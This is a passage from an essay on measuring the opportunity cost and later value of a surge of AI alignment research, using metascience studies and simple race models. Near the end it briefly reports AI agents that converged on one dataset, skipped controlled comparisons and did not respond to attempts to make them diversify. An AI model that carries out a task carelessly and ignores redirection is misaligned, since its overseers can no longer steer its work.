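Comparing medical with non-medical subjects helps to separate crowding out from general disruption. *Collateral damage* tracked publication rates for 14 medical and 14 non-medical keywords. Coronavirus papers rose from about 900 a year before the pandemic to 40,584 in 2020. If they had crowded out other work, medicine should have lost more than the rest of science, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Rates fell significantly for six of the medical keywords and ten of the non-medical ones. This suggests that general disruption caused part, and perhaps most, of the fall that Riccaboni and Verginer measured, though 28 keywords are a small sample.

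Raynaud, Goutaudier and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics and non-COVID-19 research production*, built a counterfactual by extending the 2019 trend in leading medical journals through 2020. They expected nine journals to publish 1,632 studies on subjects other than COVID-19 and found 1,344, a shortfall of 288, or 18%. They excluded a tenth journal, *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, because its weekly output of such studies had more than doubled and would have distorted the projection. Six of the nine journals cut back on other subjects, and three published about as much on them as before. Journals have limited space and editors, so these figures partly measure what editors accepted. A study that *The Lancet* turned away may have appeared elsewhere a few months later, in which case the field lost little research. Riccaboni and Verginer also warn that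 journals may have rushed COVID-19 papers into print, which would exaggerate the surge.

Alignment research had no lockdown, but its directions are so small that displacement would be hard to detect even in a year without other disruptions. The 2025 catalogue of the field lists 15 papers under activation engineering. A loss of 10 to 12% would be fewer than two papers, well within normal year-to-year variation.

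### Why newcomers matter most

How hard it is to change topic gives some idea of who a surge is likely to displace. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), which he also describes in his essay *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers studied targeted grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Each competition set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

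Myers estimated the cost of changing direction from the money offered, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists whose work is already close to a topic apply readily while others don't apply for the same money, the difference shows how much the others would need. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change in their research, more than any of the agency's common grants provides.

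Established biomedical scientists have laboratories, staff and years of specialised training. Most alignment researchers would give up much less by switching direction, and someone who trains linear probes can probably learn to train SAEs without a new laboratory, so the dollar figures don't apply to them. But it is probably still true in alignment that people who have already invested in a direction are harder to move than people choosing their first one, so many of the people a surge diverts are likely to be newcomers. In the two-direction example, these newcomers are the 30 people who would have gone to B without the surge.

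Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost of moving them. This helps the funder more than the directions those scientists leave. The calculation above treats the ten people who left B as average members of the group. If they were its best researchers, the calculation underestimates B's loss.

### Estimating what B would have produced

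An evaluator who knows exactly how many people were displaced still needs b, the worth of the neglected direction B. One way to estimate it is to find a direction of similar age and promise that gained people while B did not. Suppose such a direction grew from 15 people to 30 and its yearly output rose by 3 results. If returns are logarithmic, so that output grows as v × ln(people), doubling the number of people adds 0.69v results a year, and v is about 4.3. If B is similar, it produced about 4.3 × ln(3), or 4.8, fewer results a year with 20 people than it would have with 60.

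Jin and colleagues could match each prizewinning topic with five others because they had all of science to choose from. The alignment catalogue has about 70 agendas, and few of them will match B in age, size and kind of problem. The evaluator also has to use judgments of promise made before the surge, such as those in a funder's ranking or a published research agenda. An evaluator who picks the match afterwards will be tempted to choose a direction that did well, which makes the surge's opportunity cost look high, or one that failed, which makes it look low.

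Another approach is to wait until people enter the neglected direction and see what they find. This uses real results, and the end of a surge often frees researchers to work on something else. Linear probes, which later beat SAEs at some practical tasks, are an obvious case to examine. But later entrants have better models and software than researchers had during the surge, and some of those tools may have come from the surge itself. If 40 people produce 10 results on B in 2026, the same 40 might have produced only 5 in 2023, in which case the opportunity cost is 5 results.

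The past output of B's own researchers may also be a poor guide to what outsiders would have done there. Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, looked at biomedical papers whose authors came from fields far from the journal's usual readers. The most unexpected of these were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to reach the most-cited tenth of their year. An evaluator might therefore underestimate what a group of displaced physicists would have contributed. But the figure covers only published work, and many attempts to solve another field's problems were presumably never published.

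Expert elicitation means asking people who know B what it would have produced with 20, 40 or 60 researchers. It is quick and can draw on unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments people wanted to run but couldn't staff. Experts can be badly wrong about their own profession, though. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists expected a project to get 59% fewer citations if a rival published first, when the real penalty was nearly three times smaller. Those scientists had all had the chance to observe that penalty, whereas nobody has observed B's output at 60 people. It would help to include some questions with known answers, to show which experts are well calibrated, and to ask people from both A and B, since each group has reason to think well of its own work.

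### Simulating other choices

With enough data, a researcher can simulate a field making different choices. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues did this for biomedicine in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015). According to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*, they used more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents involving over 30,000 molecules. They treated each molecule as a point in a network, linked two molecules when a paper or patent reported on both, and defined discovery as finding new links.

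Philip Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* describes a study of papers from 1976 to 2010. The researchers used five parameters to describe how scientists chose what to study, including their preference for central molecules, which already had many links. They estimated the strategy scientists had actually followed, then tested thousands of others on a supercomputer, scoring each by how many experiments it needed to find a given share of the links now known. To use invented numbers, if the actual strategy took 1,000 experiments to find half of those links and another took 600, the field would have run 400 more experiments than the other strategy needed.

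Scientists had mostly studied molecules that were already well known and close to one another in the network, and they became more conservative over time. More efficient strategies became riskier as the field matured, linking more distant molecules. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports a companion study's finding that scientists were six times as likely to repeat a known link as to create a new one, and that this ratio held steady for 25 years.

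James Evans, who worked on both studies, later summarised the first in *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018). According to that paper, the conservative strategy was efficient while a field was young and little had been tested. It became wasteful in mature fields, where scientists kept repeating failed experiments because nobody had published the failures. Alignment is young, so concentrating on what looks important may still be reasonable in a surge. But 60 people with the same tool can use up the easy questions it can answer in a year or two, and if they don't publish their failures, they will repeat one another's failed experiments.

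There are also doubts about what the simulation measures. Ball points out that a scientist can usefully work out how a known drug acts without adding any link to the network. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, said the data could not establish whether scientists chose conservative experiments because of career incentives or because those were sensible scientific choices. The simulation also scores strategies only on finding links that are now known. It can therefore show that scientists might have found those links sooner, but it leaves out discoveries they never made, which may be the larger part of the opportunity cost.

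Simpler simulations also can't show how much scientists would have learned by choosing other topics. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* shuffled the discovery years of known interactions between yeast proteins 1,000 times. By 1995, the shuffled histories had covered about 655 genes on average, while real scientists had covered 390. Scientists clearly preferred familiar genes, but this doesn't show that they learned less, because a thorough study of 390 genes may be worth more than a thin one of 655.

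A simulation is more trustworthy if it can reproduce what really happened. *The clinical trials puzzle* models how drug developers chose which proteins to target from 2011 to 2020, using one probability for returning to a protein that others had already tested and another for staying near explored ones. The model matched the real spread of drugs across proteins only when it included a preference for popular targets. Varying the two probabilities can then produce alternative histories.

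Alignment has no equivalent of a map of molecules, because its directions differ in kind and nobody has a list of the discoveries waiting to be made. Researchers can instead run simulations on invented problems. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates scientists who copy their most successful neighbours, and each run generates a new random landscape of good and bad research strategies. This can show how copying affects a search in general, but not whether a particular neglected direction had anything worth finding.

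### Work that leaves no trace

All of these methods need some record of the neglected work, but the most important neglected work may leave the least. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues this in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He imagines two newcomers, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets some small results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Over many such careers, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problem matters more. Wentworth adds that people also flinch away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to start, and justify choosing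 an easier one afterwards.

If he is right, an evaluator who compares the surge with the visible output of neglected directions will underestimate the opportunity cost. Alice's months produced no paper, and the people who would have built on her work never came. Other research supports this mechanism. In a model of scientific rewards, Gross (2024) shows that rewards that encourage effort push people towards safe projects, because a failed project may mean either that a scientist took a risk or that they did little work. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of academic careers using language models, only 41.1% of the researchers who explored distant topics were still active after ten years, compared with about 53% of the others. The simulation illustrates how such selection could work, but is weak evidence of how strong it is among real people.

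People may have neglected the hard directions because they yielded little. Alice left because she had no traction, and another 20 people might have had none either. Wentworth allows that the easy problems may be the right ones to work on. Wu and colleagues report that a popular drug or mechanism was more likely to prove useful in a new setting than a neglected one, even in the crowded fields where the conservative strategy was inefficient. Popularity is therefore some evidence of promise, but it is far from a perfect guide. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists continue to ignore highly promising genes that they could study with existing technology.

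A direction that produced no results may have been worthless, or it may have been good but unlucky. Suppose each researcher-year on a hard direction has a 5% chance of a breakthrough worth 20 ordinary results, an average of 1 result per researcher-year, while the popular direction yields 0.2. The hard direction is five times as productive on average, yet 20 researcher-years would produce nothing 36% of the time. An evaluator who began with even odds that the direction was this good or worthless should still give it a 26% chance of being good after 20 researcher-years without a breakthrough. Its expected yield would then be 0.26 results per researcher-year, slightly better than the popular direction. If the evaluator had started at 10%, the expected yield would be only 0.04. Twenty researcher-years of failure are therefore weak evidence, and people who disagreed about the direction beforehand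 can reasonably go on disagreeing.

Wentworth's argument also implies a lower opportunity cost for the surge. He thinks most people entering alignment lack the technical background to make progress on the hard problems, and puts the necessary level at roughly that of a physicist with some years of postdoctoral research. If he is right, moving 40 typical newcomers from A to B would have achieved very little, so it would be inconsistent to count all of the surge's members as a loss to the hard problems. The opportunity cost would instead be the few capable people the surge drew away, and the money and attention that could have recruited a different kind of researcher.

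Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the forum edition of the catalogue that put sparse coding at 50 to 100 full-time people, is useful for finding candidates for B. It gives each agenda's aims, critics, funders and a sample of its output, and in some cases its staffing. Its compilers also try to record things that didn't work out. But they spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information and say that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems". Such a census is most likely to miss work like Alice's, so it doesn't settle how much neglected work there was.

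The numbers are also too rough for the displacement calculation. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 full-time people work on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. If A ended with 100 staff and B with 10 to 50, the break-even figure against an even split ranges from about 1.4 to 2.9. Output per person is no more reliable. The review lists 18 outputs each for unlearning and iterative alignment during training, although it estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment "in some sense". Most of those people are in company teams that train commercial models, and their work goes into products, so papers per head is a poor measure of what they achieve.

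Comparing successive editions could still give a minimum estimate of displacement. The review names some of the people in each agenda. An evaluator could add the listed papers' authors, then look for people who appear under B in one year and A in the next. In the two-direction example, this would find the ten people who moved but miss the 30 who would have joined B but went straight to A.

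## Reliance: tracing which results later work depended on

Estimating opportunity cost means guessing at work that nobody did. Tracing reliance avoids some of the guesswork, because it starts with real results and works back to the earlier ones they depended on. Citations are only a rough guide, since authors also cite papers for background, out of courtesy or to disagree with them.

### Backward and forward tracing

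Backward tracing starts from achievements. Suppose an evaluator chooses ten safety tools that AI companies use. For each tool, the evaluator reads the papers and code, asks the builders what they used, and lists the earlier results it relied on. The evaluator then does the same for each of those results, back to a fixed date. If 15 of the 50 items on the full list came from the surge, the surge's share is 30%.

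The surge's share of the results that later work depended on means little until the evaluator compares it with the surge's share of the effort. A surge that supplied 30% of those results did twice as well as the field's average if it used 15% of the field's researcher-years, but half as well if it used 60%.

Forward tracing starts from the surge's papers and follows the work that cites them. *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* (2020) does this for 18,197 papers from 1980 to 1984 that acknowledged an institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that funds basic biology. Another 760,516 papers cited these, and 8.4 million more cited those. Patents that cited any of the papers protected 774 drug products, 72% of the American drug products with patent information. The numbers grow steeply even from a small start. In an earlier study the paper mentions,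 29 articles led to 731 citing articles and then to 9,376.

Backward tracing covers only successes. If the surge published 300 papers and later tools used 15 of them, tracing back from those tools misses the other 285. It also misses whatever the surge contributed to achievements the evaluator didn't choose. Forward tracing includes the papers that led nowhere, but it doesn't show what else each later result needed, and after two or three steps it connects almost everything to almost everything. The 72% would probably be high for any large body of biology from the early 1980s. The share of the original papers that patents cited directly, about 18%, is a stricter and more informative measure.

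In the same study, the original papers at first received fewer patent citations than the papers that built on them, but they went on receiving citations at a higher rate for longer. An evaluator who looked after five years would have undervalued this basic work.

### Two studies with opposite verdicts

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, the classic backward trace, to find out whether its spending on research had paid off. Teams of scientists and engineers compared 20 recent weapons and other military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines and a transport aircraft, with older equipment that did roughly the same job (Department of Defense, *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report*, 1969). They looked for science and technology in each new system that the old one had lacked, then used documents and interviews to trace each innovation back to the people who first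 had the idea and showed that it could work. They called each such episode an Event and described 710 of them, perhaps a third to a half of those that a more exhaustive search would have found.

Chalmers Sherwin, who oversaw the project, and Raymond Isenson, who directed it, summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. They classed 91% of the Events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science, meaning research done without a practical problem in mind.

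The National Science Foundation, which pays for much undirected science, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations as far back as the 1850s: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique in chemistry. Its researchers classed about 70% of the events they found as "nonmission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge. This research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

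One reason for the difference is that Hindsight's teams counted only contributions made after the Second World War, and so looked back about 20 years at most. We can estimate how much this mattered by applying a 20-year limit to TRACES, where 70% of nonmission events and 38% of mission-oriented ones happened at least 20 years before the innovation. If 70 of every 100 events are nonmission and, for simplicity, the other 30 are mission-oriented, the limit leaves 21 nonmission events and about 19 mission-oriented ones. The nonmission share falls from 70% to about 53%.

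This is a large drop, but 53% is still far above the 9% that Hindsight's teams classed as science of any kind. The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining gap. Hindsight's teams studied improvements to existing kinds of equipment and left out whatever the old and new systems had in common. If a new missile used 200 ideas and its predecessor had used 150 of them, the teams would trace only the other 50, leaving out the physics that both missiles depend on. The video recorder had no earlier model to compare it with, so its history included magnetism and electronics.

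The two studies' findings also depended on how they classified research. Hindsight's narrow "undirected" category consisted mainly of small projects by one or two university researchers outside any larger programme with a practical mission. TRACES used looser definitions, and each of its teams classified its own events. Some work that Hindsight counted as technology, such as developing a new material, might have counted as nonmission research in TRACES.

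Hindsight's directors knew about most of these limits. The final report warns against using the findings to judge the value of the whole base of knowledge. Sherwin and Isenson likewise wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. A simple count of Events also ignores differences in importance, so the invention of the transistor counts the same as a modest improvement to a torpedo. The Department of Defense report singles out four groups of scientific Events, including work on the transistor, because so many systems relied on them.

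Hindsight also compared results with spending, though in a way that favoured its sponsor, the Department of Defense. From 1945 to 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. About 95% of the Events came from work the department had funded directly or indirectly. If all research had been equally useful for weapons, the other funders would have supplied nearly 40%. Their smaller share is to be expected, because they were mostly not trying to improve weapons. Tracing the research behind the electron microscope instead would have made the department look much less productive.

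An evaluator of an alignment surge can make the same mistakes. They will find that interpretability research contributed a great deal if they start from tools for describing a model's internal activity, but less if they start from methods for training models to refuse dangerous requests. If they compare each tool only with last year's version, they will miss any surge result that both versions used. It would be sensible for people with no stake in the surge to choose the achievements before anyone starts tracing.

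The evaluator must also decide how long to wait. Sherwin and Isenson found that even highly applied research often took 5 to 10 years to be used in a large system. AI developers adopt methods much faster than armies adopt missiles, so the wait can be shorter for a surge from 2023 to 2025. Even so, if no later work relies on the surge's results by 2026, that would be only weak evidence that none will.

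### Heart and lung medicine

Hindsight affected policy by helping to make commissioned research fashionable in the United States, according to *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003). Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps worried that politicians would apply Hindsight's conclusions about military research to medicine, and published their own backward trace in 1976. With the help of experts, they identified the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine, then searched the literature behind each one for the articles that had been essential to it. They judged that 62% of these key articles reported basic research and that 41% came from researchers who had not been working towards a clinical goal.

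Of the articles, 62% were basic research but only 41% lacked a clinical aim, so at least 21% were both basic and clinically oriented. For example, a scientist can study how blood clots because surgeons need to know. The 41% is therefore the better figure to compare with Hindsight's 0.3% for undirected science, and it is still far higher.

The method depended heavily on expert judgment, and Comroe and Dripps did not describe it in much detail. Richard Smith, later the editor of the *BMJ*, called the study "unscientific" in 1987. Speaking of Research's *In defense of “the scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010) calls the missing detail a minor flaw and suggests that a later researcher could fill the gaps well enough to repeat the work.

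Grant and colleagues had already tried to repeat the original study, using advances in intensive care for newborn babies, and concluded that it was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". They then switched to a different method. Experts chose five advances in a Delphi survey, which polls a panel over several rounds, and the researchers used bibliographic databases to describe the literature behind each advance. Between 2% and 21% of that literature was basic research.

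This doesn't show that the true figure for heart and lung medicine was below 62%, because Grant and colleagues changed both the branch of medicine and what was counted. Comroe and Dripps counted only articles that experts thought essential. A database search also brings in routine clinical papers, which could lower the share of basic research even if every essential article were basic. Grant and colleagues caution against reading too much into their numbers. Their more useful finding is that they could not repeat the original study. A trace that rests on expert judgment should record each vote and the reason for it, so that others can dispute a particular decision instead of the whole result.

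### If the NIH had been 40% smaller

Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat (2025) combined tracing with an explicit counterfactual. The US government had proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40%, so the economists asked which past grants a cut of that size would have eliminated, and which modern drugs were linked to those grants. The NIH ranks applications by priority when deciding what to fund, as MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* explains. The economists obtained these rankings for 1980 to 2007 and labelled the bottom 40% of funded research "at-risk". They assumed that every institute within the agency would have taken the same proportional cut.

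The economists then looked at 557 small-molecule drugs, mostly pills, that the Food and Drug Administration approved between 2000 and 2023. The agency publishes a list of relevant patents for each of these drugs. They recorded whether a patent acknowledged NIH support directly, because the invention had come out of a grant, or cited an NIH-funded paper. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts.

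| What counts as a link | Drugs linked to any NIH grant | Drugs linked to an at-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| A patent directly acknowledges the grant | 40 (7%) | 14 (3%) |
| A patent cites at least one paper from the grant | 331 (59%) | 286 (51%) |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to such papers | Not given | 65 (12%) |

The cut would have affected 3%, 12% or 51% of the drugs, depending on what counts as a link. The low figure for direct acknowledgement is typical. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* reports that 10.9% of drugs approved from 2010 to 2019 had an NIH-funded patent, and that earlier studies of public funding had found about 9%.

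The 51% looks less surprising once we allow for chance. Of the 331 drugs with a patent that cited any NIH-funded paper, 86% had one that cited an at-risk paper. Suppose at-risk grants produced 40% of the NIH-funded papers that patents cite, and each drug's patents cite four such papers at random. The chance that at least one of the four is an at-risk paper is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. So the 86% could arise even if the at-risk grants were no more important than the rest, and it would be higher if the patents cited more papers.

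The same would happen with an alignment surge. If a surge produced a fifth of a field's papers, a later paper that cited ten of them at random would have an 89% chance of citing at least one from the surge. An evaluator could truthfully report that about nine-tenths of later papers cited the surge, even though the surge's papers were no more useful than any others. Setting a minimum share of citations, as the economists did with their 25% threshold, reduces this problem.

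The study also omits vaccines, gene therapies, medical devices and surgical techniques. It follows only one step, so it misses cases where a grant led to a discovery that then led to a drug. It doesn't count the scientists who would never have trained without the agency's funding. These omissions are good reasons to think that the 3% is too low, but they don't make the 51% an estimate of how many drugs would have been lost.

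The economists note in their paper that a drug might have been developed without the research its patent cites. But Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* quotes a stronger claim they wrote elsewhere, that large cuts in the past would have meant "substantially fewer medical innovations". That may well be true, but citation links alone can't establish it. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech, in *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, that people should take the analysis seriously even if they don't take it literally.

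A study of funding gives better evidence than a study of links. In *Taking Stock*, Sampat describes earlier work with Azoulay and others that used windfalls of extra funding, which reached some research areas through quirks of the agency's two-stage review. An additional $10 million led to a net increase of about 2.3 private-sector patents. Because the study compares research areas that received more funding with those that received less, it allows for the possibility that companies would have found another way to develop their inventions. However, it can't identify which patents depended on the money, and it required decades of grants. Alignment has too few grants and too few agreed outcomes for anyone to repeat the study.

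### The removal test

Later work may have relied on a result without needing it, because the result was convenient and another would have served nearly as well. For each later result, an evaluator should ask whether it would have been possible without the earlier one, and how much more work it would have taken. This removal test applies Fogel's question about railroads to a single piece of research.

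A hypothetical tool warns when a model may be deceiving its user. Its builders cite five earlier results, three of which came from a surge.

| Earlier result | From the surge? | What the builders would have done without it | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers | No | Collected their own | 20 weeks |
| A method for training linear probes | No | Used a slower classifier | 10 weeks |
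| Software for recording a model's internal activity | Yes | Adapted an older package | 6 weeks |
| A finding about which part of the model to examine | Yes | Searched the whole model | 2 weeks |
| A survey article | Yes | Nothing different | None |

By citations, the surge supplied 60% of what the tool relied on. By added work, it supplied 8 weeks out of 38, or 21%.

However, removing the results one at a time can mislead. Searching the whole model takes two weeks with the surge's software, but suppose it would take ten with the older package. Without the surge, the builders would have had neither the software nor the finding, so they would have needed 6 + 10 = 16 extra weeks, twice the sum of the separate figures. The separate figures can also be too low because of overdetermination. For instance, if the surge produced two equally good software packages, removing either one would show no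 delay because the builders could have used the other. An evaluator judging the whole surge should therefore remove all of it at once.

As with Fogel's freight bill, the added work can overstate the loss. If the tool's benefits exceeded its costs by only 12 weeks of work, the builders would have given up, and the loss would have been 12 weeks instead of 16.

The work a result saved is also harder to estimate when many people used it. According to the Hindsight report, more than 80% of the Events were used in more than one weapon system. Suppose ten teams used the surge's software, and adapting the older package instead would have taken six weeks. If one team would have adapted it and shared it with the others, the surge saved six weeks of work in total, plus whatever the other teams would have lost by waiting. If companies would have kept their versions secret, the total is closer to 60 weeks.

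Results can also be worth much more together than apart. The Hindsight report attributes the improvement in a typical weapon to many advances, each fairly insignificant by itself, and concludes that the credit is hard to divide. If a tool needs two results and neither has a substitute, removing either one destroys the tool's entire value. Adding the two losses would count that value twice, so these losses, like marginal credits, can't serve as shares of the credit.

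The removal test depends on knowing what substitutes existed at the time. The evaluator can ask the builders, but they may overestimate their own resourcefulness or be generous to friends whose work they used. A similar tool that another team built without the surge's results is better evidence. If the answer is uncertain, the evaluator can give a range or use probabilities. For example, if there was a 70% chance that someone else would soon have released equivalent software, leaving the builders with only one extra week of work, the expected saving falls from 6 weeks to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 weeks.

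Reliance can be compared with the effort put into the surge if both are measured in working time. Suppose ten tools each saved 16 weeks because of the surge, with no overlap between them, for a total of 160 weeks, or about three researcher-years. If the surge took 40 extra researcher-years, these savings would equal less than a tenth of that time. Anyone defending the surge would then have to point to tools that could not have existed otherwise, the value of having tools sooner, or benefits that left no record.

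### What citations miss

Some of those benefits come through the people a surge trains. The Hindsight report found that ideas moved from science to technology largely through personal contact, and it named education as a major benefit of undirected research. Engineers used Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations without citing Newton or Maxwell, because they had learned them at university. Similarly, a researcher might spend two years on a surge, learn how to run careful experiments on large models, and later build a useful tool with a different method, whose paper need not cite anything from the surge. The removal test still applies to training. If the researcher would have learned the same skills in another direction, the surge added little, but if nobody else was taking on beginners, it may have made their whole career possible.

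Shared software is easier to trace, because most programs come with a list of the packages they need to run. This list is better evidence of use than a citation, because authors can forget to cite a package but their program won't run without it. Download counts are weaker evidence, because many people try a package once and abandon it. Even a required package may have had a good substitute, so the evaluator still has to ask what the developers would have used instead.

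Companies may use a research result without leaving any public record of it. Drug development has the same problem. Good Science Project points out that more than 90% of the drug patents on the official American list don't mention government funding, yet laboratory managers have said in surveys that public science informs more than 40% of industrial research projects. AI companies do much of their safety work privately, and their staff may use a published method every day without writing about it. An evaluator can ask them, but a company may prefer to keep quiet about its methods, or may exaggerate its use of safety research to look responsible. Asking what the staff would have to change if the method disappeared should produce a more useful answer than asking whether they use it.

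Negative results are the hardest to trace. A researcher who reads that a method doesn't work, and so never tries it, usually publishes something unrelated and has no reason to cite the result. Tracing backward from successful tools is especially likely to miss this benefit, because it lies in projects that never began. Suppose that, because of a negative result, ten researchers each avoid spending three months on a method that would have failed. That saves 2.5 researcher-years, possibly without the result ever being cited. If half of them would have discovered the problem within a month anyway, the saving falls to about 1.7 researcher-years. To find such savings, an evaluator has to ask researchers what they decided not to do and how long they would probably have kept at it.

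## Time to a decisive result, with and without crowding

Even a negative result can justify a surge if it comes early enough. The time saved by adding researchers and the extra effort required both depend on how much their work overlaps.

### A race between teams

Suppose n teams work on the same question, and each has a chance λ per year of reaching the decisive result, no matter what the others do or how long it has already tried. The expected wait is

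T = 1/(nλ)

If each team's success rate, λ, is 5% per year, four teams take 5 years on average to reach a decisive result and twenty teams take 1 year. Both groups use an average of 20 team-years, so crowding does not increase the total work. Economists have used races like this to study patents since about 1980. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, call them memoryless because a team's past spending does not change its present chance of success.

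These are averages, and the actual time depends heavily on luck. Four teams have an 18% chance of an answer within the first year, and twenty teams have a 37% chance of still having none by the end of it. The time one surge took is therefore weak evidence of how much the extra teams helped.

Real teams read the same papers and often try the same ideas. To allow for this overlap, suppose the chance of success grows only as the square root of the number of teams:

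T = 1/(λ√n)

With crowding, four teams take 10 years to reach a decisive result and use 40 team-years, while twenty teams take about 4.5 years and use about 89. The larger group finishes about 5.5 years sooner but uses about 49 more team-years, or about 9 for each year saved.

The square root is the γ = 1/2 case of a general rule, T = 1/(λn^γ), in which the exponent γ measures how well the teams' efforts add up. The teams' work doesn't overlap at all when γ = 1, and extra teams add nothing when γ = 0. In the table, a lone team always has a 5% chance per year of a decisive result.

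| γ | Wait with 4 teams | Wait with 20 teams | Team-years per year saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 years | 1.0 year | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7.1 years | 2.1 years | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 years | 4.5 years | 9 |
| 0.2 | 15.2 years | 11.0 years | 38 |

Whether the price is worth paying depends on what a year of waiting costs everyone else. If it wastes V team-years elsewhere in the field, the total cost is lowest with

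n = Vγ/(1 − γ)

teams. With V = 10, the best number is 30 teams if γ is 0.75, 10 if it is 0.5, and two or three if it is 0.2. An evaluator who can't estimate γ therefore can't say whether a surge of 20 teams was too large or too small.

### Stepping on toes

Growth economists have tried to measure the same exponent for whole economies. They call the loss from overlapping research "stepping on toes". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers how AI might speed up technological progress, gives a standard equation:

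growth rate of technology = α × S^γ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find ideas as technology advances.

Because S and A have risen together, falling output per researcher could come from crowding or from harder problems. The equation implies that, in the long run, technology grows at γ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers, so we can estimate only the ratio of the two exponents from long-run growth rates. For the United States from 1930 to 2015, the equation fits equally well with no crowding (γ = 1) and a β of 3.1, or with γ = 0.75 and a β of about 2.3.

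Published estimates mostly suggest a lot of overlap. A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves found an average estimate of γ of about 0.2, which *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) interprets as a sign that research is hard to do in parallel. The meta-analysis also found some publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.14 for research on computer hardware but allows values from 0.0625 to 1. Going from four teams to twenty would shorten the wait by 10% at the bottom of that range and by 80% at the top.

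An economy-wide average may also be a poor guide to any one research direction, because overlap depends on how many ideas there are to try. In *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth*, firms choose among scarce ideas without coordinating, and the ratio of firms to ideas determines how much they duplicate. Suppose each team picks one of ten promising approaches at random. Four teams will cover 3.4 approaches on average and twenty will cover 8.8, so five times as many teams cover about 2.6 times as many approaches. That gives a γ of about 0.58, close to the 0.5 of a square root. With a hundred approaches, γ would be about 0.95. A surge may therefore begin with little overlap and become crowded as its members use up the obvious ideas.

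### Sequence, thresholds and copying

The race model assumes that success could come at any moment. Many questions instead involve steps that must happen in order, such as building a tool, training a model with it and then testing that model. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites Amdahl's law from computing, under which these steps limit how much parallel work can speed things up. If two years of sequential work come before the race with no overlap, four teams take 7 years and twenty take 3, and no number of teams can finish in less than two. The larger group uses 60 team-years of work rather than 28, or 8 extra team-years for each year saved.

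*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a huge research project could produce AGI, similarly argues that money speeds up research more when researchers can test ideas quickly than when each test takes months. A surge should therefore save more time on a question where a test takes an afternoon than on one where it requires training a large model.

The model also leaves out critical mass. If a direction needs ten teams to make any progress, four teams will never reach a decisive result, and we learn nothing about overlap by comparing them with twenty.

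Copying has the opposite effect, because twenty teams that copy one another can amount to only a few independent attempts. *Athanor* (2026) gives an extreme example in which four AI agents worked on improving a language model. Within an hour all four had chosen the same collection of reasoning examples as their main training data, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. They looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets. Attempts to make them diversify failed. Human researchers have more varied backgrounds, but a surge that starts with one striking paper gives them all the same starting point.

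### Do alignment researchers' efforts add up?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with the vision to lead research sets off in a new direction and does little to speed up the others. He gives Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano as examples of leaders whose programmes don't benefit each other. He thinks assistants and operational support might make one such leader about twice as fast, but he tried several ways of getting leaders to combine their efforts and none worked.

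Soares considers this normal for a young field, but he worries about the time it implies. In a toy model he calls crappy, every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of work, so a hundred leaders would take as long as one.

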